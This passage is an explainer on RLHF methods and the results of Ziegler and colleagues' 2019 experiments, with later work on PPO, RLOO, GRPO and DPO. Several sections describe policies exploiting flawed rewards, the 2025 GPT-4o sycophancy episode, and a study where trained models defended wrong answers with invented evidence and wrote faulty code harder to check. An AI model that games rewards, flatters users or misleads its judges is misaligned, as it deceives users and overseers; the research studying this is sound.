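- The program "whitens" the rewards, dividing them by their standard deviation but keeping their mean. It then whitens the advantages and shifts their mean to zero, so the size of an update depends less on the scale of the rewards in that batch.
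- Clipping applies to the value head as well, which limits how far its predictions can move during one batch.
- The learning rate falls to zero over the run.
- The policy always writes the full number of tokens, even if it produces the marker for the end of a text along the way.

Whitening the rewards is optional. In Hugging Face's 2024 replication, whitening made summaries shorter, and the judge model chose them less often.

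In the summarisation attempt, the reward rose, but the policy didn't learn the selective copying that Ziegler and colleagues had described, and its output suggested that it had overfitted. Hugging Face found the training brittle and did not pursue it. One run took almost four days on a machine rented at $31.21 an hour and cost nearly $3,000. A failure in so few runs, with a much smaller model, is weak evidence against the original finding.

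The 2024 replication had more success with the TL;DR task, but it used the 2020 version of the method, which compares summaries in pairs and begins with supervised training. GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries above people's reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. In two runs with a one-billion-parameter model, PPO optimized a flawed reward. The full reward, including the penalty, was higher than in the other runs, but the policies had learned to write phrases with no spaces between the words, and GPT-3.5 rated their summaries above the references less than 20% of the time.

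### How a tiny constant changed the updates

While matching OpenAI's learning curves, Huang, Liu and von Werra found that PyTorch's Adam made larger updates early in training than TensorFlow's, which OpenAI had used. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. It adds a small constant, here 0.00001, to the divisor to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

TensorFlow adds the same constant to the denominator at every step. PyTorch's formula in effect multiplies that constant by √(1 − bᵗ), where t is the number of updates so far and b is a setting that is usually 0.999. This factor is about 0.03 on the first update and approaches 1 only after thousands of updates. When the gradients are tiny, the smaller constant makes PyTorch's early steps much larger.

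Hugging Face fed the same recorded prompts, continuations and rewards to each version and measured the policy after the first two epochs:

| | Original code | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

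With PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL was about six times as large and clipping was 4.4 times as frequent. Replacing the formula removed almost all of the difference, so it is fairly certain that the formula was the cause.

The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version of Adam, but GPT-2 XL, the largest, had sharp jumps in KL divergence with PyTorch's version. In one sentiment run, the divergence reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. Someone comparing two RLHF methods could easily mistake the effect of the Adam version for a difference between the methods.

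### Simpler policy-gradient methods

PPO is complex, and some of its parts solve problems that a pretrained language model may not have. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that clipping and the value head were designed for agents that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can be disastrous. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its gradients are less erratic.

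They tested this by removing parts of PPO. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and turning it off did no harm. The reward was highest with λ = 1, which relies least on the value head's predictions, and fell as λ fell. This suggests that using the value head to assign credit within a text did more harm than good in their experiments.

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, is an alternative to PPO. It treats the whole continuation as one action, multiplies the gradient of the continuation's log-probability by the reward R minus a baseline, and makes one update per batch. The baseline can be the average reward so far.

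A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) gets a better baseline by sampling several continuations for each prompt. Suppose four continuations have final rewards of 1.1, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4. The baseline for each is the average reward of the other three, which is 0.167 for the first continuation. Subtracting each baseline from its reward gives advantages of 0.933, −0.133, −0.8 and 0. Every token in a continuation gets the same advantage, and RLOO doesn't need a value head.

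Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on TL;DR and on HH, a set of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 compared each method's outputs with the reference summaries for TL;DR and with the responses people had preferred for HH. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each method won.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
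|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO did best on all three, but the size of PPO's deficit is doubtful. On HH with Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. Poor settings may have caused this collapse to very short answers. Hugging Face also used Pythia 6.9B on TL;DR, and its PPO result of nearly 80% is slightly above RLOO's 77.9%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the judges were different and Hugging Face's figure is for its best model, but they make it hard to believe that PPO is inherently ten points worse. The results do show that a much simpler method can match PPO.

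GRPO, now commonly used to train models to reason, has a baseline very similar to RLOO's. It subtracts the average reward of all the prompt's continuations from each reward, then divides by the rewards' standard deviation. For the same four rewards, the advantages are 1.51, −0.22, −1.29 and 0. Without the division, they would be three-quarters of RLOO's. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value head.

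Lambert warns that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose continuations all score about the same. If four rewards differ only by hundredths, the division makes those differences count as much as large ones. This could be a particular problem with a learned reward like Ziegler and colleagues', where such small differences may be noise. The extra weight may be useful when a program marks answers right or wrong, because a group with nearly equal scores can contain the one correct solution to a hard problem.

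### Doing without reinforcement learning

DPO needs no reward model, value head or newly generated text. It takes less compute and is easier to run than PPO, but it learns only from responses already collected.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two methods by using each to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on the same five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across six kinds of ability. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The choice of data made a larger difference. Models trained with DPO, each on one of 14 datasets, had average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0.

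In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), RLOO's lead over DPO depended on the training data. With preferences in five languages, RLOO won 51.4% of direct comparisons across 23 languages and lost 38.8%. With preferences only in English, DPO won 46.5% of the English comparisons and lost 37.5%.

Reinforcement learning did modestly better than DPO in these experiments, with some exceptions. But DPO is cheaper, which can easily outweigh that advantage, especially for a team that could spend the savings on better preference data.

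### The parts still in use

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open implementation, still lists Ziegler and colleagues' code as its first reference. The defaults in Swift, another open training library, are close to the 2019 loop.

| Part of the loop | 2019 | Later practice |
|---|---|---|
| Text for each update | Written by the current policy | The same, or by a slightly older policy |
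| Discount | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping range | 0.2 | 0.2 by default in Swift; none in RLOO |
| Updates per batch | 4 | Usually 1 to 4 |
| Value function | Extra layer on the policy | Separate network that starts as a copy of the reward model; none in RLOO or GRPO |
| KL penalty | In the reward, token by token | The same in PPO; in the loss in GRPO; often absent when a program checks answers |
| Reward whitening | On | Off by default in Swift |

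Starting the value function from the reward model gives PPO useful predictions from the first batch, whereas the 2019 value head was initialized with zeros. However, this requires a fourth large network in memory, alongside the policy, the reference model and the reward model.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still tells users to watch PPO's ratio, which should stay around 1, and to investigate if it reaches a value like 2 or 0.1. In newer systems, the ratio can differ from 1 even before the first update. Many of these systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two programs can give the same token slightly different probabilities even when their parameters are identical. According to Lambert, the major open libraries now correct for this with a second ratio, the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. They cap this ratio so that no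 single token can dominate an update, and one library sets the cap at 2. The correction matters most for long chains of reasoning, where small differences build up over thousands of tokens.

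## Results on style tasks

To check that the training worked, Ziegler and colleagues first ran it with a known reward, using the classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of the labelers. The classifier scores a text by the log odds that it is a positive review, ln[p/(1 − p)]. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, 2 means 88% and 8 means 99.97%.

### A test with a known reward

The prompts were book excerpts, and the policy was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a KL target of 8 nats. In some runs, PPO received the classifier's scores directly. In others, it used a reward model trained on a limited number of queries, each labeled with the continuation the classifier scored highest. The researchers could use the classifier to measure the true average score of any policy's text. They ran each version with five random seeds.

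With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, the policies scored nearly as well as those with direct access to the classifier. So replacing a reward with a model of someone's choices lowers the score only slightly when those choices are perfectly consistent. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes produced faster progress than the real one, which Christiano and colleagues had also seen in their work on games and robots.

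### The best reward at each distance

Because the reward was known, the researchers could also estimate how well the best policy would do. They sampled many continuations from ρ and weighted each by exp(r/β), which approximates the best policy at that β.

Suppose four samples have scores of −1, 0, 1 and 3, which average 0.75. At β = 1, their weights are 0.37, 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.83, and the weighted average score is 2.59. The KL divergence of these probabilities from equal shares is 0.79 nats. The best reward available at 0.79 nats is therefore 2.59, which gives one point on a curve, and other values of β give the other points.

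After two million episodes, the trained policies were well below this curve, but longer training closed most of the gap. The main experiments with people also stopped at two million episodes, so their policies probably had room to improve too.

The estimate only works at short distances. Four samples can't represent a policy more than ln 4, or 1.39, nats from ρ, because at that distance all the weight is on one sample. Reaching 8 nats takes at least 3,000 samples per prompt, and reaching 20 nats takes about 485 million. The trained policies kept earning higher scores at distances too large to check, but their text became less natural.

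Researchers still compare training methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, because a method can always get a higher reward by moving further from ρ. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reports a similar test using a sentiment classifier, movie reviews and GPT-2-large. Across 22 runs, DPO got the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's real scores.

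Other comparisons are more favorable to PPO. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) found that PPO and another method had very similar curves on TL;DR and on Anthropic's HH conversations, and the differences looked mostly like noise. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a better curve for a method that keeps the policy near a mixture of the original and current models. However, it plots that method's distance from the mixture rather than from the original model alone, so the curves aren't strictly comparable.

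### What people preferred

For the two tasks judged by people, Ziegler and colleagues trained models on different numbers of choices, then compared them on 1,024 book excerpts kept out of training. For each excerpt, three labelers saw two continuations from each of two models, in random order, and picked the best of the four. The model with the majority of the picks won that excerpt.

The table gives the percentage of excerpts won by the model trained offline on 5,000 choices.

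| Opponent | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 88% | 86% |
| Model trained on the classifier's scores | 77% | Not applicable |
| 20,000 choices, offline | 48% | 47% |
| 5,000 choices, online | 50% | 48% |

Taking a majority vote makes a lead look larger. If three labelers vote independently and each prefers a model's text 78% of the time, that model wins the vote on 88% of excerpts. Individual labelers could therefore have preferred the sentiment model as little as 78% of the time, which is still a large lead.

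Labelers strongly favoured one model even though they had agreed on only 38% of sentiment queries. Each of those queries contained four similar texts from ρ, and labelers agreed only if they picked the same one. In this comparison the texts came from two different models, so labelers who picked different continuations from the same model still voted for the same model.

In one excerpt, Ailia stands up in front of a man called Gunnar. The zero-shot model continued with "I will not fight." The model trained on 5,000 choices wrote that "his pretty, blue eyes were filled with contentment." In an excerpt used for descriptiveness, Ailia checks whether anyone is following her. The zero-shot model wrote "There were no signs of anyone", and the trained model wrote "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." The trained model's sentence is more vivid, but the excerpt doesn't mention anybody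 called Kaya. Labelers judged only the style, so they could still have chosen a continuation with a mistake like that.

Smiles also recur in the sentiment samples. Ziegler and colleagues print nine continuations from the human-trained model, for three randomly chosen excerpts, and someone smiles or has a great smile in seven of them, compared with none of the zero-shot model's nine. A smile is a reasonable sign of happiness, so a reader who sees one such sentence may well prefer it. Someone reading a whole page of them might not, but labelers only judged continuations of up to 24 tokens.

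The judges came from the same pool of Scale AI workers whose choices had trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" because it shows that a model has learned to please these labelers, but not that the labelers were judging what the researchers cared about. They printed samples so that readers could decide. In these samples, the sentiment model's text is plainly happier than the zero-shot model's, so the labelers' votes weren't just a shared quirk. The descriptiveness model's text is also visibly more descriptive, though less consistently.

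The experiment gives much weaker evidence about the effect of the number of labels. With 1,024 excerpts, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so none of the differences in the last two rows of the table is clearly larger than chance would produce. This error accounts only for variation in the choice of excerpts and the labelers' votes. Each model was trained only once, and the researchers left error bars off their chart because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs.

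One of their results suggests that this variation is large. A sentiment model trained on only 2,500 labels did well, but a descriptiveness model trained on the same number did badly, which they attributed to randomness in reinforcement learning. If randomness can make one run fail, it can also hide a modest benefit from using 20,000 labels or from collecting labels online.

### Why 5,000 choices were enough

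To support their view that pretraining made so few labels sufficient, Ziegler and colleagues cite *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The paper describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next character code. Although the training used no sentiment labels, one of the network's 4,096 units tracked sentiment so well that a simple cut-off on its value classified 92.3% of movie reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised this to only 92.9%.

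With those internal values as input, a simple classifier matched earlier baselines on a standard sentiment test after training on about a dozen labelled sentences, and beat every previous result after training on a few hundred. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network produced mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews.

That network had a different design from GPT-2 and was trained only on product reviews. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar finding in the smallest GPT-2. A single direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a token's vector, separates positive from negative words. The researchers found it using just 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, and one of their methods worked without labels for which were which. Pushing the network's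 activity in the negative direction made its continuations steadily more negative while they stayed fairly coherent.

Tigges and colleagues also found that these models collect information about a phrase's sentiment at punctuation marks. In a test on movie reviews, removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced a model's above-chance accuracy by 36%. This would help the 2019 reward model, which computes its score from the last token, normally a period in the style tasks. If the period's vector already contains the sentence's sentiment, the new layer mainly has to learn from the human choices how to extract it.

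There is no such direct evidence for descriptiveness, although it took equally few labels. It may have needed so few partly because of the link between length and descriptiveness that Scale AI noticed, since a reward model can learn to prefer longer text from very little data. The win rates aren't corrected for length, though the truncation rule limits how much a policy can gain from it.

More labels also bring rapidly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that preference data can support:

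gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

M is the number of pairwise comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence in nats. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, and the best of n draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 ln n).

ln M is 8.5 for 5,000 labels and 9.9 for 20,000. At the 10-nat target for sentiment, the number of labels limits the gain predicted by the formula, and increasing it from 5,000 to 20,000 would raise that gain by only 8%. At the 6-nat target for descriptiveness, the KL divergence limits the gain, so the extra labels would add nothing. These figures are rough, because the formula omits constants and Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four samples instead of comparing pairs. But an increase of 8% or less would have been hard to detect with one run per setting.

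Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results closely, with an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit) for their smallest reward model. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape is uncertain, but a curve that grows with √M reached only 0.803. They picked or reweighted up to 8,192 samples per prompt from a fixed model, much as Ziegler and colleagues had done to find the best achievable reward. They didn't train any policies.

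Learning a reward also takes a minimum amount of data, about 2,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' simulations. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal in those simulations, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. The 5,000 choices are a little above that minimum, and the mixed results at 2,500 are also consistent with it.

Learning the classifier's preferences took 20,000 to 60,000 queries even though the classifier never made a mistake, while 5,000 inconsistent human choices seemed to be enough. But the two experiments set different standards. The researchers could detect small shortfalls in the classifier experiment by comparing each policy with one that had direct access to the true reward. In the human experiment, they could only see that more labels didn't win noticeably more votes. The small model in the classifier experiment may also have needed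 more examples. The 5,000 human choices produced a model that people clearly preferred, but nobody knows how close its text came to the happiest possible at the same KL divergence.

### Why people's choices beat the classifier

The classifier-trained model lost 77% of the sentiment comparisons because its classifier had learned what satisfied customers write, while the labelers were looking for happy characters and events. Two of the model's continuations sound like reviews. In the scene with Gunnar, one continuation reads "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In another excerpt, where a man mentions a story about a local politician, the model wrote "I love that story. You should read it again."

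Some of the classifier-trained model's other samples aren't cheerful at all. The constable smiles in all three of the human-trained model's continuations of the police station scene, but the classifier-trained model writes about a boy reporting that a friend has been kidnapped.

Radford and colleagues had already run into a milder version of this problem. Their network did very well on movie reviews, but on reviews of local businesses it was only about as good as standard methods. They thought this was partly because it had learned little about things like hospitality from product reviews. Novels differ from product reviews much more than restaurant reviews do.

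The 77% probably overstates the difference in quality, because the judges came from the same group of labelers whose choices were used to train one of the two models. Scoring the samples with the classifier would have given the other model the same advantage. The two models may also have moved different distances from ρ, since the target was 10 nats for the human-trained sentiment model and 8 nats in the small-scale classifier experiment. Even so, the printed samples support the labelers' preference.

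A stand-in reward is useful for testing whether the training works, since researchers can measure the true score exactly, but it can be a poor substitute for the goal. The same caution applies to the later experiments that use a large reward model in place of human labelers. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of such a model's labels, improvement followed nearly the same curve, but random noise doesn't reproduce the errors caused by shortcuts that labelers share.

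## Results on summarisation, and why the models copied

For each summarisation dataset, the main model learned from 60,000 choices, 12 times as many as in the style tasks. Labelers strongly preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but they liked the source's first three sentences slightly more.

Besides this model, Ziegler and colleagues trained two others online, on 15,000 and 30,000 choices, and one offline on 60,000. They also tested several alternatives:

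- **Zero-shot:** GPT-2 with no further training.
- **Supervised:** GPT-2 fine-tuned to imitate the reference summaries, which are the human-written summaries in each dataset.
- **Combined:** the supervised model, trained further with reinforcement learning on 60,000 choices.
- **Lead-3:** the first three sentences of the post or article, or occasionally the first two, because the program shortened them in the same way as the models' summaries.

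Each comparison used 1,024 posts or articles, which each system summarised once. Three labelers picked the better summary of each, following the same instructions as in training, and the majority decided the winner.

### What the labelers preferred

The table gives the percentage of texts on which the model trained online on 60,000 choices won.

| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
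| Zero-shot | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised | 97% | 80% |
| Combined | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| 60,000 choices, offline | 64% | 65% |
| 30,000 choices, online | 40% | 62% |
| 15,000 choices, online | 79% | 47% |

Lead-3 beat the reference summaries by even more than the model did, 97% to 3% on TL;DR and 89% to 11% on CNN/Daily Mail, though it requires no understanding of the text. The model's win over the reference summaries therefore doesn't show that it summarises better than people do. Either the reference summaries were poor or the labelers were not judging what the researchers had intended.

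The order is different under ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference summaries. The ROUGE figures here average three versions of the score, based on shared words, shared word pairs and the longest shared sequence.

| System | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| 60,000 choices, offline | 11.1 | 25.6 |
| 60,000 choices, online | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| Supervised | 11.9 | 31.1 |
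| Lead-3 | 11.8 | 31.6 |
| Combined | 12.5 | 31.6 |

The supervised model scored higher on ROUGE than the one trained only on human choices. This is not surprising, because it had learned to imitate the kind of reference summaries used to compute ROUGE, and its training sets were much larger than 60,000 examples. The combined model had the best average ROUGE score on both datasets, yet labelers preferred lead-3 to it on 75% of TL;DR posts and 85% of news articles.

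### How much of this is noise

On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 15,000 but lost to the one trained on 30,000. On CNN/Daily Mail, it beat the 30,000-choice model and narrowly lost to the 15,000-choice one. It is unlikely that extra labels help and then hurt on one dataset but do the reverse on the other.

A 40% win rate over 1,024 comparisons is more than six standard errors from an even result, so too few test articles can't be the reason. These labelers really did prefer the summaries from the 30,000-choice TL;DR model. The likely cause is variation between training runs, since the researchers trained each model only once. Label quality may also have varied between runs.

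The comparison of online with offline collection has the same weakness. Online collection won 64% of comparisons on one dataset and 65% on the other, but each figure compares one run with one other run, and a 60–40 result in the wrong direction shows how much two runs can differ. ROUGE adds little evidence, since online collection led by three points on CNN/Daily Mail, a gap that Ziegler and colleagues warn may be largely noise, and by only 0.1 on TL;DR. They also noticed that the offline model's TL;DR summaries were often inaccurate. Online collection probably helped, since the win rates agree on both datasets, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

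The online model's TL;DR win rate over the offline model is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its results, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because it appears with the full set of results.

### What the model copied

The trained model mostly copied whole sentences, although nothing in its design encouraged copying. The first two columns below show the percentage of sentences in each system's summaries that appear in the source, which is 100 minus the percentage of new sentences that OpenAI published. For the last two columns, OpenAI's researchers read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

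| System | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 1% | 3% | Not checked | Not checked |
| Zero-shot | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Combined | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 60,000 choices, online | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

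The systems that wrote their own sentences often got things wrong. The supervised and combined models swapped names or merged several sentences into one that was false. The model that copied was nearly always accurate, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. Thirty texts is a small sample, but the gap between 26 and 8 is far too large to be chance. (The paper's text gives the copying model's accuracy as 90% and 95%, although the counts work out at 87% and 97%.)

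An accurate summary can still leave out the main point. In one TL;DR sample from Ziegler and colleagues, a post describes a television series that started well but got much worse in its seventh season. The reference summary goes through the seasons and describes the last one as terrible. The trained model copied sentences about enjoying the first five seasons and liking a supporting character, but left out the decline. The supervised model wrote "10/10 would watch again", which is the opposite of what the post says.

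The researchers call their models "smart copiers" because the models didn't always copy from the start of the source. Some posts open with a word like "hi", "okay" or "so", and some articles open with a label and a colon, such as "Winner:". The researchers measured how often a summary began with the same three words as its source. For TL;DR, this happened with 28.3% of all posts but only 0.2% of those that opened with such a word. For CNN/Daily Mail, it happened with 77.6% of all articles but only 1.4% of those that opened with such a label.

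The zero-shot model also skipped these openings. It started with the source's first three words in 10.4% of all news articles and 1.0% of those with a label. So the human choices, through the reward model r, may have taught the policy only to copy, while GPT-2 already tended to avoid useless openings. Hugging Face's later attempt, with a much smaller model, did not reproduce the selective copying.

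### Two explanations for the copying

Ziegler and colleagues first suggest that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labelers were instructed to penalise invented information but not copying. The zero-shot model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers picked them and training made copying more common. This explains how the copying started, and why labelers preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those of the zero-shot and supervised models, which invented information. The researchers did not think it could explain why labelers also preferred them to the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate too.

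Their other explanation is that labelers used copying as a quick test of quality. OpenAI describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." A labeler can find a copied sentence in the source in seconds, but has to read up to 500 tokens and think about them to decide whether a summary captures the main point. Labelers who wanted to work fast therefore had good reason to use the test. This would explain why both lead-3 and the trained model beat the reference summaries by so much, and it fits the low agreement between researchers and labelers on TL;DR.

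The researchers preferred the reference summaries because they found them better at conveying the overall message. Labelers following the researchers' instructions had chosen against the reference summaries on more than nine posts out of ten. The researchers concluded that the labels measured something other than the quality they had wanted the model to learn. Reinforcement learning had successfully trained π to produce what labelers chose. The problem was with those choices, and fast online collection had made it hard to catch in time.

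The combined model was trained using human choices that were supposed to penalise inaccuracy, yet it was hardly more accurate than the supervised model it started from (11 against 8 on TL;DR, and 20 against 19 on CNN/Daily Mail). Over the same training, the share of copied sentences about doubled on both datasets. If r had learned to recognise false statements, the model's remaining paraphrases should have become more accurate. A sample of 30 could hide a modest improvement, but these results suggest that r rewarded copying rather than accuracy.

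Still, labelers can't have relied on the copying test alone. Lead-3 consists entirely of copied sentences, while 29% of the trained model's TL;DR sentences were new. Labelers who checked nothing else would have favoured lead-3 by much more than 55% to 45%.

### How good the reference summaries were

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found that even labelers they had trained and supervised closely rated lead-3 above the CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, lead-3 averaged 6.23 and the references 5.54. Lead-3 was about 50% longer, and longer summaries cover more. Corrected for length, its average was 5.68, still slightly higher than the references.

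The researchers suspected a mistake and read through a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, labelers had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The reference summaries are the "highlights" that news sites print beside a story for people who have already seen the headline, and the dataset doesn't include headlines. They concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

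This weakens the 2019 argument for news articles. The researchers told labelers in 2019 to penalize summaries for including information missing from the article, so some labelers may have voted against the references because they were following that instruction.

The case for a labeler shortcut is much stronger for TL;DR. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying baselines did poorly there in their human evaluations, whereas in 2019 lead-3 had beaten the references on 97% of posts. But Reddit users write these reference summaries themselves, sometimes as a joke or an afterthought, and Stiennon and colleagues had removed the weakest ones. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, after finding that those under 16 tokens were usually of low quality. Ziegler and colleagues describe no such filter. Better references therefore explain part of the reversal, though probably not all of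 it.

### The second attempt

Stiennon and colleagues, six of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, set out to fix the labels. Besides moving to large batches and pairs of summaries, they changed how labelers worked. OpenAI says in its post about the project that it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour regardless of output, which removed the reward for rushing. Labelers had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post being summarised. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post, and it meant they could not judge a summary only by looking for its sentences in the source.

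The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters compared with 774 million in 2019. Each policy started from a supervised model, and its reward model learned from about 65,000 comparisons, all on Reddit posts.

| TL;DR summaries from | Preferred to the reference |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, about ten times larger than the next | 43% |
| 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human choices | 61% |
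| 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human choices | About 70% |
| The same model, corrected for length | About 65% |

These win rates are far below the 96% of 2019, but they are more meaningful because labelers in these comparisons agreed with researchers as often as with one another. Labelers also gave the largest model's summaries 7 out of 7 in 45% of cases, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the supervised model of the same size. Without any training on news summaries, the model averaged 5.25 on CNN/Daily Mail articles, close to the references' 5.54, with summaries little more than half as long.

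The new models copied less than the 2019 ones. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shares with its source, as a percentage of the summary's word pairs. Training on human choices lowered this from 48.9% to 46.0% for the larger model and raised it from 49.0% to 53.3% for the smaller one, so it did not consistently increase copying. In 2019, the same kind of training had roughly doubled the number of copied sentences, even when it began from a supervised model.

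Better labels can't fully explain this. In 2019, starting from the supervised model had by itself cut the share of copied TL;DR sentences from 71% to 6%. Stiennon and colleagues changed the starting point, the model size and the labeling together, so their results can't separate the effects. They also had no supervised model trained on summaries that took as many hours to write as the comparisons took to judge. Such a model might have closed some of the gap.

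Some preference for copying is reasonable. When both summaries came from the small supervised model, labelers chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, and the researchers did so 62% of the time. Overlap with the source is a modest sign of accuracy even for careful readers, but it becomes a problem when people rely on it instead of reading.

### From copying to length

Labelers in the second project had a milder bias, toward longer summaries. In pairs from the supervised models, they chose the longer one about 54% to 57% of the time. OpenAI reports that its policies nevertheless moved to the longest length allowed. Longer summaries cover more, so some of the added length was a real improvement, but the reward model exaggerated the labelers' preference. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the new version higher less than two-thirds of the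 time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

A small bias in the labels can therefore become a strong habit in the policy, because training keeps reinforcing whatever earns reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews later evidence of this, including a finding that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. It warns that correcting for length may lead training to exaggerate other traits that people reward, most likely flattery and a confident tone. The correction can also remove useful information. Two methods that weakened the link between reward and length made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people had good reason to want a long answer.

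Reward models can add biases of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four of them on pairs in which one response had been altered to show a particular trait, and compared their choices with people's. The gap was largest for vague language and jargon, at over 50%, and smallest for structured formatting, at about 15%. For flattery, the models and the people chose the altered response at similar rates. A better reward model would not fix the bias toward flattery, because it would match the human preference more closely.

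People still take shortcuts when they judge. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares chatbots' answers, cautions that some users may vote without reading both answers, or may judge by length, tone or formatting.

### Flattery in a released product

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to a later OpenAI statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down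 ratings, and the changes weakened the main reward signal.

A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, much as a choice in 2019 recorded which summary a labeler could approve quickly. But ChatGPT's users were rating answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, so flattery could sway their ratings more than those of paid labelers reading strangers' posts.

### Can training teach a model to mislead its judges?

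The copying model pleased labelers with true sentences, but a model that learned to make false answers convincing would be worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens, using two tasks whose answers they could check.

In the first task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In one version, the reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences, and in another it was trained on people's judgments of such arguments. In the second task, the model wrote a program. Pilot tests had shown that people check programs with two or three simple test cases, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

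The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges could consult the story or run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed what people believed:

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
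|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. When the researchers trained on the true answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

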